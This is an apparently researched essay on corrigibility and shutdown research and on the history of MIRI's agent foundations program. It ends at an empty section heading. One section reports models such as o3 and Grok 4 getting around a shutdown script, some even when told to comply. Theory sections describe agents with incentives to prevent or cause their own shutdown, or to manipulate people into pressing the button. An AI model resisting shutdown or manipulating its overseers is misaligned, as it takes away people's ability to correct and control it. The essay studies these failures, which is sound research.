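From 2016, corrigibility attracted more researchers from outside MIRI than the topics in highly reliable agent design, so its history is a partial test of whether more people would have advanced the agenda. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known early contribution, came from Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. It returned to a remedy that Soares and his colleagues had rejected, making the agent uncertain about its goal, and worked out when that remedy succeeds.

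In their game a robot wants whatever is good for a human but is unsure how good a certain action would be. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows what the action is worth will allow it only if it is good, so waiting is worth 8. In general, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

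$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb E[U_a\mid U_a>0]\Pr(U_a>0),\ \mathbb E[-U_a\mid U_a<0]\Pr(U_a<0)\big\},$$

where $U_a$ is the action's value to the human. Here Δ is the smaller of 8 and 4. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The result depends on the press carrying information. If the switch tripped at random 10% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the agents in the 2015 paper were at best indifferent to the switch because they treated the press as just another event in their environment.

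The proof assumes that the human decides correctly and that the robot is uncertain what the human wants, and the robot defers less as either assumption weakens. If the human in the example makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*q*, so the robot stops deferring once the human errs more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. Researchers have disagreed over whether it is desirable that a machine may ignore a shutdown command from a person it expects to choose badly. The robot's incentive to wait also falls toward zero as it becomes surer of what the human wants, and a robot that is completely certain defers only to a human who never makes a mistake.

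Other papers relaxed the assumptions of the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series, allows any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the robot each know things the other doesn't, and shows that giving either of them more information can make the robot defer more or less. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human of limited rationality who sends the machine messages about her preferences. They again find that the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

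None of this resolves the example of the drugged humans. The robot learns from a button press only if its designers have correctly described how human behavior relates to human interests. If they haven't, the robot will misread the attempt to stop it. Carey developed this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), named after the family of models that includes the off-switch game. He also tried compensating the robot for shutdown. The simplest version gives the robot the reward it would expect to receive from the point where it reaches the button. The robot may still prefer a route that avoids the button, or modify itself so that it has no button.

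### Three theorems about the button

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped to give a machine the right kind of goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked what could keep a machine shutdownable if its goals turned out wrong. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers any agent whose preferences meet a few general conditions, rather than agents with specific utility functions. At some moment, the agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed.

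He proved that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it thinks at least one step ahead, and that it prefers a higher chance of getting what it prefers. It also assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, apart from the effects of trying.

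Thornley's next theorem makes it unlikely that a useful agent with complete preferences would have no preference about the button. Preferences are complete if, whenever the agent lacks a preference between two options, improving either one makes the agent prefer it. Suppose such an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them, so in the other 30 it has a reason to influence the button.

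His remaining theorem is that patience makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between ⟨5, 5⟩, a life in which it gets 5 now and 5 later, and ⟨5, shutdown⟩. A patient agent will give up something now for enough later, so it might prefer ⟨4, 8⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩ and ⟨5, 5⟩ to ⟨6, 2⟩. By transitivity, it prefers ⟨4, 8⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, so it gives up 1 now to avoid shutdown. It also prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨6, 2⟩, so it gives up 1 now to be shut down later. A more patient agent will give up more now to cause or prevent shutdown.

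Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proofs but doubts that they describe dangerous cases. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something foul but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could do serious harm, and an agent that cares about human wishes also cares whether it has defied one. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike manipulating the shutdown button, but didn't think anyone could verify that the dislike was general and strong enough. They disagree mainly about how badly training might go wrong, and theorems about preferences can't settle that.

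Thorstad also finds the evidence from existing systems thin. He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions also explained how to shut down. Nothing harmful was at stake in these tests, so they provide little evidence about how a system with a strong reason to resist would behave. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any recorded run of an agent into such a test.

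### Incomplete preferences

Thornley looked for a condition in his theorems that a designer could drop, and chose to drop completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. The agent might prefer six paperclips to five in a long life, but lack a preference between a long life with any number of paperclips and a short life with one. Lacking a preference here means that the agent chooses at random.

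An agent that chooses at random might seem likely to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces a clean choice between a short life and a long one. Its actions only shift the probabilities, and it gives every length some chance whatever it does. He assumes that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't pay to make one of them likelier, just as a customer who likes all the flavors equally won't bribe an ice cream seller to bias the wheel that picks one. It follows that the agent never pays to make its life longer or shorter. He applies this to an agent that cares only about paperclips:

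| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Average paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer compares the averages and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares outcomes separately for each length of run. At every length, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip, so the agent allows it. The proposal's main attraction is that this works even when the agent's goal is worthless to people. Designers wouldn't have to get the agent's values right, only make it indifferent in this particular way to how long it runs.

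The proof that the agent never resists shutdown assumes that for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every length of time the agent might run and better for at least one, so it wouldn't apply if the agent lost nothing by resisting. Another worry is that a trader can lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of swaps until it pays for something it could have had free, so the agent might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it.

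Thorstad's strongest objection concerns usefulness. He describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to vary the length of their lives and still collect coins. The agents scored almost perfectly, but the score compared them only with the best possible performance at each length. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary learner presses it and collects both coins. An agent with no preference about length presses it only some of the time, however many coins the longer game contains. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this. The loss matters when an agent has to keep itself running to do its job, which is probably true of many jobs people want done.

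This agent also won't repair a broken shutdown button, a gap it shares with the indifferent agent of 2015. The repair involves some loss and makes an early shutdown more likely, and the agent never accepts a loss, even of 0.01, to change how long it runs. Thornley acknowledges that his proposal doesn't cover repairing safety measures, being modified by programmers or building new agents.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's approach with the off-switch game. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a human, and attaches a yes-or-no shutdown instruction to every act. One requirement is that once the human has asked for shutdown, blocking it is always worse for the machine than some alternative. The analysis calls for all three features in the title. Non-Archimedean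 utilities can rank one consideration so far above ordinary reward that no amount of reward could outweigh it.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) takes the opposite approach and proposes building machines whose goal is to be shut down. If such a machine escaped human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn people of what it could do. Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that a machine like this has a reason to manipulate people into pressing its shutdown button, perhaps by behaving dangerously. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks.

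### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks the trouble comes from combining corrigibility with other goals. In a series of posts that opens with *0. CAST*, short for "corrigibility as singular target", he argues that corrigibility should be an agent's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies this idea to large general-purpose models, whose overriding objective would be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Such a model would fetch coffee only because those people wanted it. It would have no separate goal that shutdown could frustrate, and it would repair a broken shutdown button because those people would have less control without it.

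This addresses the failure that defeated utility indifference, but it depends on a definition of empowering someone. Harms proposed a formal measure of a person's power over the agent and later described flaws in it, though he still defends the strategy. Without a good measure, the old objection to preserving the button "at all costs" may apply again, because an agent with no other goal has no reason to skip one more check. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion with Harms, Jeremy Gillen doubted that an early attempt at the strategy would make a superintelligent system behave better.

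Little empirical evidence bears on their disagreement. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025 for the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, there were no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the proposal, and Harms was asking for collaborators.

### What still lacks a definition

The additional researchers established when an uncertain machine should defer to a person, and which assumptions about preferences lead an agent to interfere with its own shutdown. They also trained small agents that are close to neutral about how long they run. They did this mostly by concentrating on the first of the 2015 requirements, that an agent tolerate being turned off. Thornley and Thorstad both say they set the other requirements aside.

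The rest is nearly as vague as it was in 2015. There is no generally accepted account of what it means for an agent to preserve its shutdown behavior as it changes, or of how many resources it should devote to doing so. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) identifies preserving shutdown behavior as the condition that the original designs provably fail. Manipulation is no better defined. Thornley notes that an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by satisfying its user is not, and that the difference depends on what people want. Even "shut down" has no agreed meaning for a machine that is halfway through constructing a building. In a January workshop paper, Nayebi (2026) defined corrigibility by paraphrasing the five conditions that Soares and his co-authors had set for their button.

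## What MIRI said had failed, and when

MIRI's leaders moved their main effort away from agent foundations in 2017, a few months after publishing logical induction, because they had come to think they had less time than they had assumed. They didn't say the agenda had failed.

### The change of focus in 2017

In August 2016, MIRI still planned to make progress on agent foundations and begin its new machine learning agenda. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) replaced that plan the following April. Senior staff now thought it more likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human thinking skills, would arrive soon. One piece of evidence was DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which went from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best in only months. MIRI was impressed that it did so mostly with existing techniques. The change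 of opinion was modest, and MIRI's combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. But Soares decided to spend the year on new directions that were "very preliminary and exploratory", and to keep them private until at least late 2017.

MIRI also graded its own progress at the time, rating the largest technical result in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Logical uncertainty and world-models got a 5 for both 2015 and 2016. Decision theory got a 3 for both years, and Vingean reflection got a 3 and then a 4. Only the work on correcting an agent's mistakes and specifying its goals did badly, with no grade above a 2.

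For 2017 Soares predicted lower scores in three of the five areas and no change in the other two, partly because researchers would spend fewer hours on some areas and partly because he expected progress to be harder. The result was better than he expected. By then MIRI had regrouped the topics under "Embedded Agency", and its *2017 in Review* (2018) gave robust delegation, which included Vingean reflection, a 4 against a prediction of 1. MIRI credited progress on the tiling problem and a clearer understanding of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes it. World-models fell to 2, as Soares had predicted. MIRI graded itself, so the scores are poor evidence of how good the work was, but they show that its leaders didn't think agent foundations had stopped producing progress when they turned to other work.

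MIRI lost confidence in its machine learning agenda and cut it back in 2017, after prioritizing it for about a year. It called the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research, and the researchers working on it left on good terms for other projects.

Asking for donations that December, MIRI (2017) said it was exploring new directions while continuing to push on agent foundations. It planned to hire mostly software engineers, and it warned donors that the new work was an experiment, meaning most things it tried wouldn't work.

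### What is public about the 2017 directions

Most of what outsiders know comes from the *2018 Update* by Nate Soares (2018), which several of his colleagues helped to write. The new directions grew out of separate ideas of Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a predecessor around 2015. Soares described three themes:

- Find new low-level foundations for optimization that are transparent by design. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments that reduce their errors.
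- Work out how parts of cognition could be transparent without going back to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI.
- Run experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that people had put into software before.

The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematicians, and often reasoned about it using type theory, a branch of logic that sorts expressions into kinds and restricts how they combine. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) described Edward Kmett, one of the new research staff, as a noted Haskell developer. The researchers weren't trying to beat existing machine learning at speed or ease of use. MIRI released no technical details, but Soares wrote that the algorithms would not be telling cat pictures from other pictures anytime soon.

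The new work had the same aim as agent foundations. Soares called this aim "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, at ten he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, but by twenty he had learned the concepts mathematicians had developed to make sense of it. He described the new work as attacking the same sort of problem from other angles, and thought readers who saw no value in logical inductors would see none in it either. Its main attraction was that good engineers could contribute, whereas MIRI had only known how to speed up agent foundations with an unusual kind of mathematician.

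The two programs also shared staff. While concentrating on the new directions, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." He said that agent foundations remained "a major focus" and that researchers were studying it in parallel.

The same post announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Soares feared that a theory of how to aim optimization might also help people build more powerful AI. He gave two analogies from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors and makes no calculation faster, so publishing it could not speed up AI. Probability theory can't recognize a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. He thought nobody could tell in advance which of the two an insight would resemble.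 He also reported that researchers, himself included, had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and that they thought more freely when everyone in the room had agreed to share nothing.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, would get less outside feedback, and would give donors less to judge it by. The policy covered most of MIRI's research, so the published record of agent foundations after 2017 is also incomplete. In 2020 MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

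### The statement of December 2020

Soares wrote in 2018 that no one involved expected the new research "to die soon". In December 2019 MIRI (2019) told donors that it had added eight research staff toward a goal of about ten. It felt that it was making steady progress on the new directions but was disappointed by the concrete results.

A year later MIRI published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the domain was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. Slow progress was part of the reason for giving up, because Soares believed the whole field was working under a deadline and a project that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue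 the work, and others moved on to different experiments. Many of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

Outsiders can't tell which of his three explanations is right, or how far the failure counts against agent foundations, because both the theory and the code are private. If the theory was at fault and drew on ideas from the older agenda, some of those ideas may be flawed too, but a software problem would not affect agent foundations.

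In that announcement, MIRI showed no sign of having lost interest in the older work. It named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public research of the year. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was easier to misread. It reported less concrete progress than expected and said MIRI was scaling back "these research directions", which readers could understand only if they knew which directions the 2018 post had described.

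One LessWrong user took the news to mean that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that it was still pursuing agent foundations and embedded agency and was scaling back only the directions begun in 2017. The user explained that by agent foundations they had meant any attempt at a basic understanding of agency. That arguably included the 2017 directions, so the two hardly disagreed about the facts. Bensinger remarked that "agency foundations" might have been a better name for the agenda.

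### From regrouping to the end of the team

MIRI (2024) listed four activities for 2021 and 2022: searching for more promising plans, supporting both agent foundations and the 2017 directions on a smaller scale, talking with others working on risks from AI, and writing up its views. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to enlarge it.

In 2022 Bensinger described Soares and Yudkowsky's view of MIRI's research as he understood it, noting that neither had checked his wording. He said they thought the research was producing results, but too slowly for any of MIRI's past or current work to matter much to human survival. MIRI's staff in those years distinguished between research directions with a "tiny scrap" of hope and those with a significant amount. The first kind deserved funding, inside MIRI or elsewhere, and several directions qualified. MIRI would put all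 its resources into the second kind, as it once had with its 2017 directions, but by 2022 its leaders knew of none.

Judged that way, agent foundations no longer qualified as MIRI's main work, though MIRI continued to fund it. MIRI then changed its goals. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive the previous autumn, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He thought it very unlikely that alignment research could advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some at MIRI expected, and the public and policymakers had been more willing to listen to warnings. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI, though one of them expected it to take 52.

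Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, recorded her disagreement in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run, and wanted MIRI to draw on its experience with agent foundations to produce theory that regulators and AI companies could use. Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed with her more than Bourgon did, because they thought people should raise their own intelligence before attempting technical alignment. MIRI nevertheless said it was continuing its alignment research programs.

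MIRI cut two projects within six months. In May it shut down the Visible Thoughts Project (Harlan 2024, *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter*), which was unrelated to agent foundations. That project began in 2021 to build a data set for training models to reveal more of their inner workings. In June MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers.

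Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. As AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it run itself under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella with its own restricted funding, before deciding that separating made the most sense. They praised the team's work as "stellar" and called it a true attempt at one of humanity's most crucial challenges. They didn't say that the team had failed or that it was working on the wrong problems.

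Readers on LessWrong asked why an organization that wanted governments to halt AI development would drop research that needed the time a halt would provide. Bensinger replied in the comments on MIRI's newsletter (2024) that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to projects that would be useful only after a pause, but that its leaders didn't have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He added that he thought it was good, on balance, that the work existed.

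His answer suggests that lack of time was not the whole explanation. If MIRI's leaders had believed that agent foundations would succeed given another twenty years, continuing it would have fit naturally with campaigning for a halt to gain that time. They may have doubted that it would succeed even then, thought a halt too unlikely to plan around, or expected the researchers to do better elsewhere. MIRI's public statements don't make clear which.

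Lack of money was probably not the reason. MIRI (2024) reported at the end of the year that it expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and finish with reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. It said it had changed strategy because alignment research, its own and the field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It also said it had scaled back its own research in late 2020 and 2021. Those dates are right for the 2017 research directions and for the effort as a whole, but the agent foundations team did not shrink until it left MIRI.

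### Accounts from inside

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The discussions that led to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and looking for grants and work had taken up more. He planned to keep working on tiling because several people, some of them still at MIRI, had advised him to continue roughly the same research.

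Demski was less forgiving about secrecy. Doing very private research had left him somewhat burned out. He wrote that people at MIRI had always assumed something would happen if they came up with something good enough, but he never learned what. He also thought secrecy had slowed the research, because private work gets none of the feedback that public work does. Soares had predicted in 2018 that the policy would speed research up considerably, but neither man offered measurements. Demski could draw on years of working under the policy, though he had also just lost his job when he wrote.

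The most favorable judgment from inside MIRI came from Duncan Sabien, an employee speaking for himself in a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser. Asked which past projects had worked, he called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". He said it had produced a great deal of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. He contrasted it with a "research push of 2020/2021", which he said had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He most likely meant the 2017 research directions, though the dates match only roughly. He didn't name any of the team's ideas or anyone who had adopted them, so his remark is better evidence of the team's reputation within MIRI than of its influence elsewhere.

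MIRI has said little on the subject since. The newest posts on its updates page in autumn 2026 are about an international halt to AI development, China's statements on AI governance and a news service called *AI StopWatch*. MIRI does not reconsider agent foundations in any of them.

### The dates together

MIRI worked on agent foundations for more than a decade, but it was the main effort only from 2013 to 2016, and MIRI planned to spend half of the research team's time in the second half of 2016 on the machine learning agenda. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI's leaders had their strongest hopes for the 2017 research directions. From 2021, a team continued the agent foundations work, but nobody was trying to enlarge it, and MIRI was looking for another plan. The record therefore reflects about four years of concentrated effort and more than seven years of side work, some of it unpublished.

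| Date of statement | Program | What MIRI announced | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2017 | Agent foundations | Fewer new public results expected that year; new private research begins | AGI may come sooner; fewer hours and harder progress in some areas |
| November 2018 | Machine learning agenda of 2016 | Less focus on it since 2017 | Less obviously tractable than MIRI's other research |
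| December 2020 | 2017 directions | "Largely failed"; leaders move their main efforts elsewhere | Too slow for the time available; underlying cause left open |
| January 2024 | Technical research in general | Probably a lower priority than policy and communications | Alignment research very unlikely to advance fast enough |
| June 2024 | Agent foundations | Team leaves MIRI | Significant results unlikely "within the relevant timeframes" |
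| December 2024 | Alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere | New focus on policymakers and the public | Progress "far too slowly to prevent disaster" |

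## Were there too few researchers?

In 2021 Garrabrant estimated that MIRI had averaged about four agent foundations researchers over the previous decade, counting only those whose work was public enough for outsiders to notice a lack of progress. MIRI grew much larger than that, but most of the people it added worked on something else.

### Staff and money

In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, Soares (2015) told donors that a research team of three had published five papers at four conferences in the previous twelve months, finished two more that were due to appear, and written about ten technical reports. He expected a larger team to make progress "much more rapidly", because each researcher would get longer stretches of uninterrupted time and MIRI could run more workshops and work with more academics. He said MIRI could expand to ten core researchers within a year with $500,000, and could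 start a second team that approached alignment from another angle with $6 million. Donors gave $631,957.

By autumn 2016 MIRI had seven technical researchers and seven contractors, not counting Soares, who was mainly an administrator. It expected to spend slightly less than it had budgeted that year because it had taken on fewer researchers than planned. Donors had already passed the target for a team of ten, so suitable people seem to have been scarcer than money at that point. Money mattered more for the next stage. MIRI eventually wanted 13 to 17 technical staff, which would cost $3 million to $4 million a year, and it called itself "fairly funding-constrained" after that autumn's fundraiser closed $160,000 short of its goal. Soares had also set what he called a very ambitious benchmark, which was to have by 2020 a version of AIXI that could reason about a world containing itself. He presumably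 had the larger team in mind.

MIRI's spending for each year is in its tax filings, which ProPublica's nonprofit database lists under *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The staff numbers below come from MIRI's fundraising posts and cover all its research programs. The staff numbers for 2017 and 2018 were calculated by subtraction from later figures.

| Year | Spending | Research staff |
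| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | 3 in the summer, with 2 about to start |
| 2016 | $1.76 million | 7 in the autumn |
| 2017 | $2.12 million | about 11 in December |
| 2018 | $3.66 million | about 13 in November |
| 2019 | $6.05 million | 19 in December |
| 2020 | $7.72 million | 20 in February |

MIRI spent $0.70 million in 2013, and its budget grew elevenfold over the next seven years. It spent about $50 million from 2013 to 2024, but only about $5 million of that from 2013 to 2016, when agent foundations was its main effort.

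The filings don't divide spending by program, but some details suggest where the later money went. The best-paid employee in every year from 2018 to 2021 was Edward Kmett, the Haskell developer. MIRI (2018) wrote in its fundraiser that it was also hiring for agent foundations, "though at a much slower pace" than for the engineering-heavy program it had begun in 2017. For the newer program, it wanted people as capable as a very good Google programmer and didn't require a doctorate or research experience. For agent foundations, it generally hired people its staff already knew from online forums, visits and summer programs. If the agent foundations team in early 2020 was close to the average size of four that Garrabrant gave, it made up about a fifth of the research staff.

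Any shortage of money had ended by 2021. MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions that year and ended it with net assets of $29.6 million, more than four times its annual spending. It could have afforded a much larger agent foundations team but didn't try to build one.

### Forty researcher-years

Four people working for ten years make 40 researcher-years. Suppose that solutions to the agenda's main problems arrive independently and at a constant rate, as radioactive decays do, with one solution every *T* researcher-years on average. The probability of seeing none in 40 researcher-years is then

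$$\Pr(\text{no solutions})=e^{-40/T}.$$

This is 5% when *T* is 40/ln 20, or about 13. Hypotheses are usually rejected only if they give the observed result a chance below 5%, so the record can't rule out a rate of one solution every 13 or so researcher-years. At that rate, a team of 13 would have produced about one solution a year, and MIRI would only have needed to carry out its hiring plan.

MIRI's record rules out that the problems were easy, but not that they were very hard. If a solution took five researcher-years on average, MIRI should have found eight, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 3,000. If a solution took 1,000 researcher-years, the chance of finding none would be 96%. Someone who initially thought 40 and 1,000 researcher-years per solution equally likely would now give them probabilities of about 28% and 72%. That shift is noticeable, but not enough to settle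 where a funder should put its money.

The number of solutions may be one rather than zero, because logical induction arguably counts. If it does, the same 5% standard allows anything from one solution every 8 researcher-years to one every 780. The 40 researcher-years also covered several problems. Divided equally among the four topics of highly reliable agent design, they come to ten each, and ten researcher-years without a solution are compatible with one every three or so. With so little work on each topic, the lack of a solution is almost no evidence about how hard that topic was.

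Garrabrant offered his estimate in a discussion with John Wentworth about this kind of inference. Wentworth had argued that MIRI's slow progress was only weak evidence that agent foundations is difficult, because MIRI had mostly not been aiming at a general theory of agency. Garrabrant replied that MIRI's target was close enough to Wentworth's that its record should count as if MIRI had pursued his goal for half as long. That leaves 20 researcher-years, which by the same calculation is too few to rule out a rate of one solution every seven researcher-years. Garrabrant thought this record called for only a modest loss of confidence, and Wentworth agreed. Wentworth gave his own program about a 50% chance of success, partly because he expected other people, including MIRI's team, to do much of the work.

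All these numbers are based on the assumption that every researcher-year is equally likely to produce a solution. Someone who thinks the work was limited by insight would reject that assumption. If solutions come quickly once the missing idea arrives and hardly at all before it, much as happened with logical induction, the rate is not constant, and doubling the staff might not halve the wait.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Four people who share an office and read each other's drafts are likely to get stuck in the same place, so their 40 researcher-years may amount to far fewer separate attempts. This makes the lack of results even weaker evidence that the problems are hard. It also means four more people in the same office might have added little.

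### Evidence of a shortage

In January 2024, when MIRI announced its turn toward policy, a reader replied on LessWrong that people had hardly tried to solve the alignment problem. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to it, and said many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists of the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether because they were so committed to the idea of absolute rest. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the final step. The field looked stuck until Albert Einstein published the theory, so the reader saw little reason to predict future progress from present confusion.

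If this is right, MIRI needed people who thought differently more than it needed additional people like those it had. The estimate is one reader's impression and covers alignment as a whole, so even fewer people must have made an original attempt on the 2014 agenda.

Comparisons with other large efforts also suggest that agent foundations never got much labor. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a LessWrong essay, gives estimates, mostly made by AI models, of how much work several famous problems took. The models' estimates for alignment ranged from under 10,000 person-years to more than 20,000, so only the orders of magnitude deserve any trust.

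| Effort | Person-years |
| --- | --- |
| MIRI's agent foundations team over a decade | about 40 |
| Thermodynamics, 1820–1880 | 500–1,200 |
| The P versus NP problem, since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 |
| Safety of steam engines, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo program | 3.3–3.7 million |

Most of the work on steam safety was routine, and boiler inspectors alone accounted for 10,000 to 20,000 person-years. Agent foundations is more like thermodynamics, because MIRI wanted concepts that engineers could later rely on. By these figures, Sadi Carnot, James Joule, Rudolf Clausius and the others who worked out thermodynamics put in 12 to 30 times as much labor as MIRI's team. If a new science normally takes that much labor, MIRI stopped long before anyone could expect a result.

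P versus NP makes the same table harder to interpret. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook stated it precisely in 1971, and mathematicians have since given it roughly a hundred times as much work as MIRI gave agent foundations. They have shown that three general methods of proof can't settle it, but the question is still open. According to the essay, agent foundations work is so abstract that few people are qualified for it, which would make it difficult to scale up. Thermodynamics and P versus NP are also both famous, and the comparison leaves out the many small theoretical programs that came to nothing and were forgotten.

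MIRI's own statements about what it lacked are more direct evidence of a shortage. In 2016 it named technical writing as one of its main bottlenecks and asked for help from people who could write up research already done. That work needed only more people. Levine's question about the length of proofs is another task of this kind, because anyone with the training can start on it now.

### Evidence against a shortage

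Daniel Dewey believed in 2017 that MIRI's staff did not think their group was too small to keep making steady progress. He also thought MIRI could scale up its work on highly reliable agent design if it had more money, which was unusual in AI safety, where staff time was generally scarce as well. These beliefs are compatible, since a team can use more people without being so small that it stalls. If he was right about the staff's opinion, the researchers did not think a shortage of people was keeping them from a solution.

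Dewey doubted that the work would apply to real AI systems, but he thought MIRI was about the right size for finding out whether he was wrong, because evidence could accumulate and other AI researchers would have a chance to come across the ideas and take them up. His employer, Open Philanthropy, then increased its support, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. It was still skeptical of MIRI's research, but a favorable outside review had strengthened the case that the research might turn out to be extremely valuable.

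MIRI mostly used its larger income for its other program. Looking back on 2017, MIRI described its work as "now much more scalable" with the number of good mathematicians and engineers it employed, which implies that its earlier work had been less so. If MIRI's managers had believed that a shortage of researchers was holding back agent foundations, they would have had little reason to look for other research that could absorb new people.

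The scalable program offers some evidence of how well MIRI could predict the effect of hiring. In December 2019, despite disappointing results, MIRI (2019) was still optimistic about its "ability to convert further research staff hours into faster progress". It had doubled its research team in two years, was running eight workshops a year to find recruits, and planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. Twelve months later, Soares wrote that the program had largely failed. It was separate from agent foundations, and its failure may have had nothing to do with headcount. Still, MIRI had chosen the work partly because ordinary engineers could do it, and the faster results it expected from hiring more people did not come.

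By 2022 MIRI was also describing the people it lacked in narrower terms. Rob Bensinger wrote that its top hiring priority was people who could generate promising new ideas for alignment, and that they seemed to be rare. MIRI would have thought it crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas held a shred of hope, either as an employee or through another funder. He also wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of different approaches, so that the field could move to whichever worked best. Most of them would fail, so tripling their number would not triple the output, but it would raise the chance that somebody had a good idea.

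### What happened as the field grew

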